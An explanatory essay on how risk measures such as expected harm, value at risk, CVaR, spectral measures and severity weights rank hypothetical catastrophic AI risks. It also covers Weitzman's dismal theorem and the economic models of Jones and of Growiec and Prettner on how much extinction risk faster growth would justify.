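# How the choice of tail quantile and severity weight changes estimates of catastrophic AI risk

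## What quantiles, tail averages and severity weights measure

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an AI system causes, or helps someone cause, harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths from a weapon it helped design or the collapse of a power grid it attacked. Such events are too rare to count, so analysts describe them with a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible amount of harm, from none to extreme. A whole distribution is awkward to write into a law or company policy, and regulators, developers and forecasters usually want one number. A risk measure is a rule for reducing the distribution to that number.

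Many risk measures come from finance and safety engineering. They differ in how much of the tail (the rare, most severe outcomes in a distribution) they include and how heavily they weight the worst of those outcomes. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about which of two systems is more dangerous.

Two hypothetical systems illustrate this. Over some fixed period, system A has a 1% chance of causing 10 units of harm and otherwise causes none. System B has a 0.005% chance (1 in 20,000) of causing 1,000 units and otherwise causes none. A unit could be a death or a million dollars without changing the arithmetic.

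### One pair of systems, several measures

The mean, or expected harm, is the sum of each possible harm $x_i$ times its probability $p_i$:

$$\mathbb{E}[X] = \sum_i p_i x_i .$$

The mean is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 for A and 0.00005 × 1,000 = 0.05 for B, so B is safer by a factor of two on this measure. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, adopts the mean as its main definition of risk but warns that the mean alone cannot show whether the risk comes from many small accidents or a few enormous ones.

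The textbook also presents a curve of exceedance probabilities, which engineers use to plot the probability $P(X \ge x)$ that harm is at least $x$, for every severity $x$. When harm is measured in deaths, the plot is called an FN curve, which analysts of nuclear power introduced in the 1960s. A's curve is at 1% up to 10 units and at zero beyond that, while B's is at 0.005% up to 1,000 units. Someone who compares the two at a threshold of 5 units will prefer B, but someone who compares them at 100 will prefer A.

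A quantile runs the other way, from a probability to an amount of harm. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, write it as

$$q_\alpha(X) = \min\{x : P(X \le x) \ge \alpha\},$$

where the quantile level $\alpha$ is the share of outcomes that lie at or below the chosen point. People in finance call the result value at risk, or VaR. At the 95% level both systems score zero, because each of them does no harm at all in more than 95% of cases. At 99.9%, A scores 10 and B still scores zero. B's score stays there until the level passes 99.995%, and then it jumps to 1,000. A regulator who asked only for the 99.9% quantile would conclude that B was harmless. Exactly at 99%, where A's distribution has a jump, the answer even depends on whose definition one follows: the formula above gives 0 for A, while the variant in *Efficient and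 Adaptive Estimation of Portfolio Weights with Spectral Risk Measures* (2026) gives 10.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average harm over the worst fraction of outcomes. It averages all the quantiles above the chosen level:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 q_p(X)\,dp .$$

At the 99% level, CVaR is the average harm over the worst 1% of outcomes. B's worst 1% consists of a 0.005% chance of harm of 1,000 and a 0.995% chance of zero harm, so its CVaR is 5. A's harm is 10 throughout its worst 1%, so its CVaR is 10 and B again ranks as safer. At 99.5%, both systems have a CVaR of 10. At 99.9%, B's CVaR is 50 while A's is still 10, so A ranks as safer.

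At any level up to 99%, the worst $1-\alpha$ of outcomes includes all the harm that either system can do, so CVaR equals the mean divided by $1-\alpha$ and ranks the systems as the mean does. Above 99%, A's CVaR stays constant while B's doubles each time the fraction halves, so B's eventually overtakes it and the ranking reverses.

The inverse of CVaR is the share of worst outcomes whose average equals a stated severity, which Norton and his co-authors call the buffered probability of exceedance. For B at a severity of 10, it is 0.5%, a hundred times the plain exceedance probability of 0.005%, because it also depends on how far past 10 the harm would go.

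*CVaR* here always means the average of quantiles, which Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, calls "expected shortfall". He uses "CVaR" for the average of the losses at or beyond VaR. The two measures agree for continuous distributions but differ when a distribution has jumps, as both invented systems do. B's VaR at 99% is zero, its average of quantiles is 5, and the average of its harms strictly above zero is 1,000. Authors also use $\alpha$ differently. Acerbi uses it for the size of the tail, so his 1% is Norton's 99%. He also counts profits as positive, which puts the bad outcomes on the left.

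The maximum is the worst outcome with nonzero probability, which is 10 for A and 1,000 for B. CVaR approaches the maximum as its level approaches 100%. The maximum gives a catastrophe the same score whether it is remote or likely, and for AI risk it would often be the same number for every system people worry about.

A severity-weighted mean works differently, by rescaling each harm before averaging. With a non-negative function $h$ of the amount of harm,

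$$\mathbb{E}[h(X)] = \int h(x)\,dF(x),$$

where $F$ is the distribution of harm. Mosler (1997) offers three readings of this formula: one person's expected disutility, the total illfare of a society in the utilitarian sense, or total detriment. If $h(x)=x^2$, A scores 0.01 × 100 = 1 and B scores 0.00005 × 1,000,000 = 50. When $h$ rises faster than in proportion, as the square does, the measure expresses what Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call catastrophe aversion: a preference, between two loss distributions with the same mean, for the less spread one.

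| Measure | System A | System B | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.05 | B |
| Probability of 10 units or more | 1% | 0.005% | B |
| Probability of 100 units or more | 0 | 0.005% | A |
| VaR at 95% | 0 | 0 | tie |
| VaR at 99.9% | 10 | 0 | B |
| CVaR at 99% | 10 | 5 | B |
| CVaR at 99.5% | 10 | 10 | tie |
| CVaR at 99.9% | 10 | 50 | A |
| Maximum | 10 | 1,000 | A |
| Mean of squared harm | 1 | 50 | A |

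Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) lead to opposite conclusions at the same 99.9% level, so a report that names only the level leaves the conclusion undetermined.

### A general weighting over quantiles

The mean and CVaR belong to one family. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of all the quantiles,

$$\rho_\phi(X) = \int_0^1 q_p(X)\,\phi(p)\,dp ,$$

in which the weights $\phi(p)$ are never negative, never fall as $p$ rises, and add up to one over the whole range. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), which brings these measures into the training of language models, gives the formula in this form, with higher quantiles meaning higher costs. Equal weights everywhere, $\phi(p)=1$, give back the mean. A weight of $1/(1-\alpha)$ on every quantile above $\alpha$ and zero on the rest gives CVaR. One can build any other member of the family by mixing CVaRs at different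 levels.

CVaR is a rather crude spectral risk measure because it gives every quantile in the tail the same weight. *Spectral Risk Measures* (2011) objects that this makes no allowance for a user who is averse to risk. In the comparison at 99%, for example, CVaR ranks B as safer than A because B's tail average is lower, even though B's worst case is a hundred times A's.

A gentler choice is to keep the mean and add some CVaR to it. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, do so for image-generating models, with the objective

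$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[X] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X).$$

With CVaR at 99.9%, the mixture ranks the two invented systems equally when $\lambda$ is about 0.00125. In terms of $\phi$, this seemingly negligible weight on the tail means that the worst outcome in a thousand counts about 2.25 times as much as each of the others. Under this two-step weighting, any larger factor makes B the more dangerous system. Many people would consider a factor of 2.25 mild, but it is less clear that they would say the same of "a weight of 0.00125 on the tail average", although the rule is identical.

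Spectral measures weight an outcome by its rank, while severity weights depend on how large the harm is. CVaR at 99.9%, a spectral measure, puts the same weight on the worst thousandth of A's outcomes as on the worst thousandth of B's, even though A's harms never exceed 10 units. Squaring puts extra weight on a 1,000-unit harm whatever its rank. Doubling every harm therefore doubles any spectral measure but quadruples the mean of squared harm.

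### How the shape of the tail governs the effect of the level

Both invented systems have a single bad outcome, but real harms vary in size. The effect of changing the level then depends on how quickly harms become rarer as they get larger.

Two standard shapes mark out the range. In an exponential distribution with mean $1/\lambda$ ($\lambda$ is now a rate, not a mixing weight), the quantile is $-\ln(1-\alpha)/\lambda$. Each tenfold cut in the size of the tail, from one outcome in a hundred to one in a thousand and so on, *adds* the same amount of harm. In a Pareto distribution the exceedance probability falls as a power of the harm, $P(X>x) = (x_m/x)^a$, where $x_m$ is the smallest possible harm and $a$ is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. The quantile is

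$$q_\alpha(X) = \frac{x_m}{(1-\alpha)^{1/a}},$$

so each tenfold cut in the size of the tail *multiplies* the harm by $10^{1/a}$. However far out one goes, the figure does not settle down.

Norton and his co-authors derive the matching formulas for CVaR. CVaR is VaR plus the mean for an exponential distribution, and VaR times $a/(a-1)$ for a Pareto, because the part of a Pareto distribution beyond any threshold is also Pareto with the same index. The factors below follow from these formulas.

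| Shape of the tail | Quantile at 99.9% ÷ quantile at 99% | Quantile at 99.99% ÷ quantile at 99% | CVaR ÷ VaR at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Pareto, $a=3$ | 2.2 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Pareto, $a=1.5$ | 4.6 | 21.5 | 3 |
| Pareto, $a=1.1$ | 8.1 | 65.8 | 11 |

With an exponential tail, moving from the 99% to the 99.9% quantile raises the estimate by 50%. With a Pareto tail and $a=1.1$, the same change multiplies it by about eight, and using CVaR instead of VaR multiplies it by another eleven.

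The choice of quantile level can also reverse the ranking of two distributions with the same mean. An exponential distribution with mean 3 has a 95% quantile of 9.0, while a Pareto distribution with $a=1.5$ and smallest harm 1, whose mean is also 3, has a 95% quantile of 7.4. At 99% the Pareto quantile is higher, 21.5 against 13.8, and at 99.9% it is 100 against 20.7. An evaluator who uses only the 95% quantile would therefore judge the heavy-tailed system to be safer.

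When a distribution has a heavy tail, extreme outcomes can account for most of the mean. In a Pareto distribution with $a=1.1$, the worst 1% of outcomes supply about 66% of the mean, compared with about 6% in an exponential distribution. In the Pareto case, reporting expected harm therefore doesn't avoid arguments about extreme events.

When $a$ is 1 or less, the mean and CVaR at every level are infinite. Actual harm is limited by the number of people and the amount of property that can be lost, so in practice the analyst has to cap the distribution, and both measures then depend on the cap. With $a=0.5$, for example, a cap a hundred times higher makes the mean about ten times larger. VaR stays finite without a cap, which is one advantage. All of this assumes that $a$ is known, but it is hard to estimate from a handful of extreme events.

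### Why finance came to prefer CVaR to VaR

VaR is easy to explain and it was the common measure in finance before CVaR. The best-known argument against it starts from Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, who set out four properties that a sensible measure should have and called a measure with all four coherent. In terms of harm, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if one system never does less harm than another, its figure is no lower.
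- Positive homogeneity: doubling every harm doubles the figure.
- Translation equivariance: adding a fixed harm to every outcome adds that amount to the figure.
- Subadditivity: the figure for two risks together is no higher than the sum of their separate figures.

VaR is not subadditive, so diversification can increase it. Suppose a company serves all its customers with one copy of system A, which has a 1% chance of causing 10 units of harm. Its VaR at the 98.5% level is zero because the chance of harm is below 1.5%. The company then splits its customers between two copies that fail independently, each with a 1% chance of causing 5 units of harm. The chance of the full 10 units drops from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance of any harm rises to just under 2%. Because this is above 1.5%, VaR rises from 0 to 5. CVaR at the same level falls from 6.7 to 5.0.

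The same failure matters to anyone who adds up figures from several developers. Each of the two copies has a VaR of zero, so their VaRs sum to zero, but the pair together has a VaR of 5 units. This example depends heavily on the copies failing independently. If they run the same model and fail on the same trigger, splitting the customers changes nothing and both measures return to their single-copy values.

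*Expected Shortfall and Beyond* gives a case with two independent Pareto losses in which the VaR of the sum exceeds the sum of the VaRs at every level. But *Subadditivity re–examined* (Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2005) uses theory and simulations to look for such violations and concludes that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications. This is a reasonable defence of VaR for financial portfolios, but a weaker one for catastrophic AI risk, where a small chance of one very large loss, which caused the problem described above, is the normal case.

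A simpler objection to VaR, which does not depend on subadditivity, is that it does not measure how large the losses beyond the quantile are. *Expected Shortfall* describes VaR as the minimum loss in the worst cases and expected shortfall as the expected loss in them. If system B's accident were a thousand times worse, its VaR at 99.9% would still be zero.

CVaR had a practical advantage as well. It is the solution of a minimisation over a single number $\gamma$,

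$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_\gamma \left\{ \gamma + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(X-\gamma,\,0)]}{1-\alpha} \right\},$$

and the best $\gamma$ is VaR itself. For B at 99.9%, $\gamma = 0$ gives 0.05/0.001 = 50, as before. Optimisers can handle an expression of this sort far more easily than a bare quantile, and AI researchers who train models against their worst outputs rely on it.

Whether CVaR is coherent depends on how it is defined. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* shows that averaging the quantiles in the tail gives a coherent measure, while averaging the losses beyond VaR can give an incoherent one when the loss distribution has jumps.

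Acerbi proved that a weighted average of quantiles is coherent exactly when the weights are non-negative, add up to one, and never give a worse outcome less weight than a better one. VaR fails this condition because it puts all its weight on a single quantile and none on anything worse. The mean, CVaR at any level and every mixture of them satisfy it. Acerbi found no natural choice among these on purely financial grounds, and he treated the weights as a statement of the investor's own attitude to risk. Coherence is therefore a reason to drop VaR, but it doesn't help in choosing between CVaR at 99% and CVaR at 99.9%, and the choice between A and B depends on which of those levels is used.

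The severity-weighted mean also fails the test when the weight is a square, because it violates positive homogeneity, which requires the measure to scale in proportion to losses. This is not a serious objection to the measure. Someone who thinks that one accident with a thousand deaths is worse than a thousand accidents with one death each is deliberately rejecting proportionality, and the four properties were not intended as arguments against that view.

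### Four distributions behind the word "tail"

Everything so far applies to any distribution of harm. In AI risk, people use "tail" for at least four distributions, and a 99.9% level means something different in each.

A language model samples its answers at random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and dangerous instructions another time. The elicitation probability $q$ is the probability that a given input makes the model produce a specified behaviour in one sampled output. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the chance of at least one harmful output in $k$ samples as $1-(1-q)^k$. If $q$ is one in 10,000, a single test will almost certainly find nothing, while 10,000 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one harmful answer. For this reason, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) scores 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful queries. If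 the answers have graded scores, one can also compute the CVaR of those scores.

Each input to a model has its own elicitation probability. An evaluator can summarize these probabilities across a population of inputs, called the reference distribution, as an average failure rate or as a high quantile, such as the value for the worst input in a million. Both figures depend on the population. The same model can have a low failure rate among ordinary customers and a high one among people trying to break it.

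Outputs and inputs are easy to mix up because a single formula may contain both. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training objective that takes the CVaR over a model's responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. Suppose the same rule is applied to harm across a thousand equally common prompts, one of which always draws an answer worth 100 units of harm, while the rest always draw harmless answers. The 99% CVaR is 100 for the bad prompt and zero for the others, so the average over prompts is 0.1. Pooling all the answers before taking the CVaR gives 10, which is a hundred times higher solely because of the order of the two steps. Liu and colleagues also doubt that any single risk level will suit all uses, since medical advice calls for more caution than casual conversation.

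The severities of harm in the world form another distribution, measured in deaths or money over a period of time. FN curves, VaR and CVaR in units of harm, and the whole comparison of systems A and B all refer to this distribution. A model's failure rate is not a point on it. Most harmful answers presumably lead to no injury, so to estimate harm from the failure rate, an analyst needs to know how often someone acts on a harmful answer and how much damage follows.

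Finally, experts give different probabilities of an AI catastrophe, and these forecasts also form a distribution, which can be summarized by its median, mean or an upper percentile. If nineteen experts say 1% and a twentieth says 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is about 3.5%. The spread of this distribution reflects disagreement among the experts. New evidence could lower the twentieth expert's forecast to 1% without changing how severe a catastrophe would be. The 95th percentile of the forecasts describes the views of the most worried experts, not the worst 5% of outcomes.

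## How weights on severe outcomes change the ranking of risks

Experts who agree on the whole distribution of deaths per year might still weight large disasters differently. The simplest scheme is a power weight, which counts an event with $N$ deaths as $N^b$. Setting $b=1$ gives ordinary expected deaths, and $b=2$ gives the squared-harm measure that ranked system B as worse than system A.

### Where the ranking flips

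One hypothetical risk has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100 people, and another has a 1 in 100 million chance each year of killing a million people. The weighted score of each is $pN^b$, where $p$ is the annual probability, $N$ is the number of deaths and $b$ is the severity weight.

| Power $b$ | 100 deaths, 1 in 1,000 | 1 million deaths, 1 in 100 million | Higher-ranked risk |
|---|---|---|---|
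| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 deaths, by a factor of 10 |
| 1.25 | 0.32 | 0.32 | tie |
| 1.5 | 1 | 10 | 1 million deaths, by a factor of 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10,000 | 1 million deaths, by a factor of 1,000 |

The tie comes where the extra weight on size exactly offsets the lower probability:

$$b^* = \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{\ln(N_2/N_1)} = \frac{\ln 10^5}{\ln 10^4} = 1.25 .$$

The value 1.25 applies only to this pair of risks. If the million-death event had a probability of 1 in 10 million, the two would tie at $b=1$, and at 1 in a billion they would tie at $b=1.5$. A tenfold error in the probability therefore has the same effect on this ranking as a change of 0.25 in $b$. A tenfold error would not be unusual for an event that nobody has observed, so people who seem to disagree about values may disagree about the probability instead, or vice versa.

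The effect of a power weight also depends on the shape of the tail. If deaths follow a Pareto distribution with tail index $a$, the weighted mean is infinite once the exponent $b$ reaches $a$, just as the plain mean is infinite when $a$ is 1 or less. With $a=1.1$, expected deaths are finite, but the weighted mean at $b=1.5$ is infinite unless the analyst caps the size of the largest disaster. Raising that cap a hundredfold makes the weighted mean about six times larger.

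### Should a death in a large disaster count for more?

When regulators lower the maximum allowed probability of a multiple-death accident more than tenfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, they are in effect choosing a $b$ above 1. One argument for this is that large disasters destroy the capacity to recover. Hospitals and the food supply keep working after an accident that kills 100 people, but they might not after one that kills 100 million, and many people who survived the event itself would then die of hunger or untreated disease.

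A defender of $b=1$ can accept all of this and reply that the analyst should add the later deaths to $N$, and that also raising $N$ to a power would count them twice. This seems right in principle. In practice, though, an estimate of $N$ may well cover only the immediate deaths, and a power above 1 is then a crude way to account for the later ones. It is crude because a power weight rises smoothly from two deaths upwards, whereas collapse presumably begins only beyond some threshold.

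The other main argument concerns future generations. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the step from 99% to 100% is much worse than the step from peace to 99%, because only extinction also prevents all later lives. People who think that someone who never exists cannot be a victim will reject this. Even those who accept it have little reason to use a power weight, because a separate term for extinction would fit the argument better. Suppose that killing all 8 billion people now alive also prevents a trillion later lives. Counting those lives multiplies the loss by about 126, roughly what $b=1.21$ would do for 8 billion deaths. But the same $b$ would also make each death in a 100-person accident count about 2.7 times as much as a single death, though no future generation is at stake there.

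The case for $b=1$ is that each death is equally bad for the person who dies, however many others die with them. Raising the exponent to $b=1.5$ gives an accident with a million deaths the same score as a billion separate deaths, so a planner who followed the rule would let nearly a billion people die one at a time to prevent it. At $b=1.25$ the figure is about 32 million. Few people would accept either trade, which suggests that $b$ should exceed 1 only slightly, if at all, at this scale.

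A related argument concerns each person's risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, an economic analysis of whether faster growth is worth a risk of extinction, Jones (2023) treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everybody dies, since each person's chance of dying is 10% in both cases. A planner with $b$ above 1 would sometimes accept an independent 11% risk of death for each person to avoid a 10% chance that everyone dies together, which would make every person less safe. Jones acknowledges that many people feel his two cases are not equivalent.

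*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) points out that people can hedge against their own deaths by having children, but extinction kills the children too. The paper cites evolutionary work that predicts more aversion to shared risks than to equal but independent ones. This explains why someone might reasonably care about more than their own 10% risk of death, but explaining how an attitude evolved does not show that a planner ought to adopt it.

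### Weighting outcomes by rank

A person can hold that every death counts equally and still dislike risk. Ordinary expected utility theory leaves no room for this combination, because it puts all risk aversion into the curve that converts outcomes into utility. Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), proposed a rule called risk-weighted expected utility that separates the two. List the possible utilities from worst to best as $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_n$. Then

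$$\mathrm{REU} = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(u \ge u_i)\big)\,(u_i - u_{i-1}) .$$

The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of getting at least that much. If $r(p)=p$, the result is expected utility. If $r(p)=p^2$, an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of only 25%, so the person is cautious.

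Suppose 100 people will certainly die under one policy, while another has a 50% chance of 190 deaths and otherwise none. Expected deaths are 100 and 95, so someone who simply minimises them takes the gamble. A cautious person with $r(p)=p^2$ who counts each death as $-1$ scores the gamble at $-190 + 0.25 \times 190 = -142.5$ and the certain loss at $-100$. They prefer the certain loss even though they count every death equally.

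Under Buchak's rule with $r(p)=p^2$, a small probability $p$ of $N$ deaths scores $-N + (1-p)^2N$, or about $-2pN$. The rule therefore doubles the weight on both the 100-death risk and the million-death risk, and their ranking stays as it was at $b=1$. Any $r$ with a finite slope at 1 also leaves the ranking unchanged once both probabilities are small enough. Reversing the ranking requires an $r$ whose slope becomes infinite at 1, such as $r(p) = 1-(1-p)^c$ with $c$ below 1, which turns a disaster's probability $p$ into $p^c$. The two risks then tie at $c=0.8$, the reciprocal of 1.25. When utility is proportional to harm and $r$ is convex, Buchak's rule is a spectral risk measure.

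Rank weights, unlike power weights on deaths, can also make extinction look attractive. In *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, Richard Pettigrew (2024) examines the longtermist argument that preventing extinction is a top priority because the future could hold an enormous amount of good. The future could also hold an enormous amount of misery. Pettigrew keeps the longtermist's assumptions about value but replaces expected utility with a risk-sensitive rule that gives extra weight to the worst case, which here is the miserable future. He argues that such a rule can favour hastening extinction.

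In an invented example, extinction has a value of 0, a long happy future 100 and a long miserable one $-100$. If humanity survives, it has a 60% chance of the happy future and a 40% chance of the miserable one. Survival then has an expected utility of $+20$, which ranks it above extinction, but with $r(p)=p^2$ it scores $-100 + 0.36 \times 200 = -28$, which ranks it below. Under this weighting, survival ranks above extinction only if the chance of a happy future exceeds about 71%.

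With the same numbers, a slightly better chance of survival lowers the risk-weighted score when the probability of survival is below about 77%, and raises it when the probability is higher. Pettigrew's conclusion therefore depends on particular probabilities as well as on risk aversion. One can read the argument as a reason to reject rank weighting, or as a warning that giving more weight to the worst case doesn't always mean giving more weight to extinction.

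### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Power weights and rank weights both give a definite answer as long as the weighted average is finite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman used climate change as an example to argue that the average may not be finite for catastrophes. He called this result a "dismal theorem".

The argument begins with a utility function that economists use routinely,

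$$U(C) = \frac{C^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

or $\ln C$ when $\gamma=1$, where $C$ is consumption and $\gamma$ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The value of one extra unit of consumption is then $C^{-\gamma}$. If consumption halves, an extra unit becomes twice as valuable at $\gamma=1$ and four times as valuable at $\gamma=2$. As consumption approaches zero, its value rises without limit.

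Weitzman then asks how much consumption people today should give up to secure one certain unit in the distant future. The answer is proportional to the average of $C^{-\gamma}$ over all possible futures. Write $Y=\ln C$ for the growth of consumption, net of climate damage. If $Y$ has a normal distribution with known mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[C^{-\gamma}] = \exp\left(-\gamma\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 s^2\right),$$

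which is finite. Many standard results in economics rest on this formula.

The problem arises because $s$ is unknown, so an analyst has to infer it from a limited number of observations and average over its possible values. In the standard case, this averaging turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution. The two are almost the same near the middle, but the probability of an extremely bad $Y$ falls as a power of its size under the Student-t, and faster than exponentially under the normal. The value of an extra unit, $e^{-\gamma Y}$, grows exponentially as $Y$ falls. This growth eventually outpaces the Student-t's decline in probability, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but the average remains infinite with any finite amount of data. When $\gamma$ is above 1, expected utility is minus infinity.

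Assuming that consumption cannot fall below some floor easily removes the infinity, so Weitzman did not think the infinity was the main point. He based the floor on how much extra consumption a society would want in return for a small risk of its own destruction, by analogy with the value economists place on a statistical life. With $\gamma=2$, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption if that value is 100 times annual consumption, and about 0.1% if it is 1,000 times. As the value rises, the floor falls and the average grows without limit.

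A simplified version shows how much the floor can matter. Suppose future consumption never exceeds today's, $1/C$ follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, and $\gamma=2$. The table gives the average value of an extra unit of future consumption, relative to that of an extra unit today.

| Floor on consumption | Tail index 3 | Tail index 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of today's | 3.0 | 37 |
| 0.1% | 3.0 | 123 |
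| 0.01% | 3.0 | 397 |

The analyst can cut the tail at any of these points and get the same answer if the index is 3, but if it is 1.5, each tenfold reduction in the floor roughly triples the answer. Without a floor, the result is infinite whenever $\gamma$ is at least as large as the index. This is the same rule as for power weights, with $\gamma$ in place of $b$. Weitzman's own model is more extreme because its power-law tail applies to the logarithm of consumption, so any risk aversion that stays above zero makes the result infinite.

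Weitzman estimated about a 5% chance that climate change eventually causes more than 10°C of warming and about a 1% chance that it causes more than 20°C, though he called both figures crude. He concluded that a cost-benefit analysis that omits the worst outcomes because they are speculative may omit most of what determines its result.

### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

William Nordhaus, whose models shaped much of climate economics, replied in several papers. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) uses building codes to illustrate the issue. A city that plans for earthquakes with an annual probability of at least 1% might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. The city then repeats the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. Usually the distance soon stops changing, and the remaining tail is irrelevant. If the distance instead grows to 200 metres, then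 400, then 1,000, and never stops growing, there is no best policy. Nordhaus calls this "strong tail dominance".

He thinks real problems seldom have this property. His most basic objection is to the utility function. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even if it is $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Nobody would do this, so near-zero consumption must be extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

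Nordhaus also disputes the evidence for such heavy tails. Weitzman had averaged the 95th percentiles from 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Averaging quantiles can make the tail look far heavier than the combined evidence warrants. In a numerical example, Nordhaus splits 10,010 observations into a group of 10 and a group of 10,000. The average of the two groups' 95th percentiles for the estimated mean is 0.36, while pooling the data gives 0.02. Nordhaus also uses ice-core records to put an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had anticipated such a limit and answered that the damage from such temperatures would remain almost unbounded for practical purposes.

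Nordhaus examined ten-year falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to see how heavy the tail of economic disasters is. Falls of more than 50% made up 1.1% of the observations. He estimated a Pareto index of 4.2 for all the disasters and 2.4, with a wide margin of error, for falls of more than 70%. By his condition, an index of 3 would produce an infinite result only if risk aversion were at least 4, a level he considers higher than people normally show.

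The margin is thinner than that because Nordhaus derives his condition for the power in the density of consumption but estimates the power in the exceedance probability, which is larger by one. When the condition and the estimate use the same power, the infinity appears once risk aversion reaches the index itself. An index of 2.4 is not far above the value of 2 that Weitzman uses for $\gamma$. The data also come from countries that could still trade with and receive aid from the rest of the world, so they are weak evidence about a disaster that affects everyone at once.

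The objection most relevant to decisions is that the theorem does not model a choice between policies. If no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, they are equally bad under every option and do not affect the comparison. An infinite expected loss therefore does not by itself favour any action.

Robert Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, also rejects an unlimited value for the last units of consumption. He shows that if this value has a ceiling, the average is finite even with a heavy tail, and that a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one, because it can put more probability on outcomes that are bad but not extreme. On this view, an analyst should ask how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and whether the tail is heavy or thin matters little.

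Weitzman (2011), in the same symposium as Nordhaus and Pindyck, said he cared far more about the simple ideas behind his approach than about its technicalities. The critics seem right that the infinity comes from an unrealistic utility function. But Weitzman's practical complaint still applies with a finite ceiling, because somebody has to choose the ceiling, and that choice determines the result when the tail is as heavy as the one in the right-hand column above. Nordhaus ends by listing "robotic enslavement" among the events that justify careful attention to tails.

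### How much extinction risk would faster growth justify?

Economic models of AI catastrophe avoid the dismal theorem by treating extinction as a finite loss. They assign zero utility to death and positive utility to being alive. A planner can then weigh the risk of extinction against the gains from growth, and there is some probability at which the two balance. In these models, the curvature of the utility function determines how good extreme wealth is, whereas in Weitzman's argument it determines how bad poverty is.

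In the simpler of two models, Jones lets a society run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption by $g=10\%$ and carries a probability $\delta$ of extinction. The society should stop when

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta},$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes this to be about 6 in the United States today, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and annual consumption per person is about $40,000.

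If $\delta$ is 1%, the society should continue until $v$ has risen from 6 to 10. With $\gamma=1$, $v$ rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. With $\gamma=2$, $v$ rises linearly with consumption, so consumption has to grow by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4%. With $\gamma=3$, the total risk is 2%. But if $\delta$, an annual probability that nobody can measure, is 2%, the society should not run the AI at all, whatever its risk aversion, because the expected loss in the first year would be worth 2% × 6 = 12% of consumption and the gain would be only 10%.

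In the other model, society takes a single extinction risk when it adopts AI, and growth then rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year. Growiec and Prettner similarly consider an AI takeover that raises growth from 1.75% to 30% in their optimistic case, with a discount rate of 3%. The table shows the highest one-time extinction risk each planner would accept.

| Risk aversion $\gamma$ | Jones, 10% growth | Jones, infinite consumption at once | Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth | 30% growth, year of life fixed at 6 |
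|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in Jones) | 35% | 93% | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | – | – | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 0.00115% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | – | 3.2% |

When $\gamma$ is above 1, utility from consumption has an upper limit. In Jones's model with $\gamma=2$, the limit is 7 units a year and people today already have 6. The total discounted value of future life is 325 units without AI, 341.7 with 10% growth and 350 with infinite consumption. Extinction would lose all 325 units and 10% growth would add only 16.7, so the planner accepts at most a 4.9% risk of extinction for that growth. When $\gamma$ is 1 or below, utility has no limit, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that implication unappealing and prefers a higher $\gamma$ partly for this reason.

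Growiec and Prettner's figures fall far more steeply, from 45% to about one in 87,000. Curvature explains only part of this. They measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to stay alive and set utility to zero at that minimum. Their results match starting consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum. At $\gamma=2$, people at that level already have 99.998% of the maximum possible utility, so growth can add almost nothing. These assumptions also make a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption at $\gamma=1.5$ and 47,000 at $\gamma=2$. At US consumption levels, that is about $17 million and $1.9 billion, compared with Jones's $250,000.

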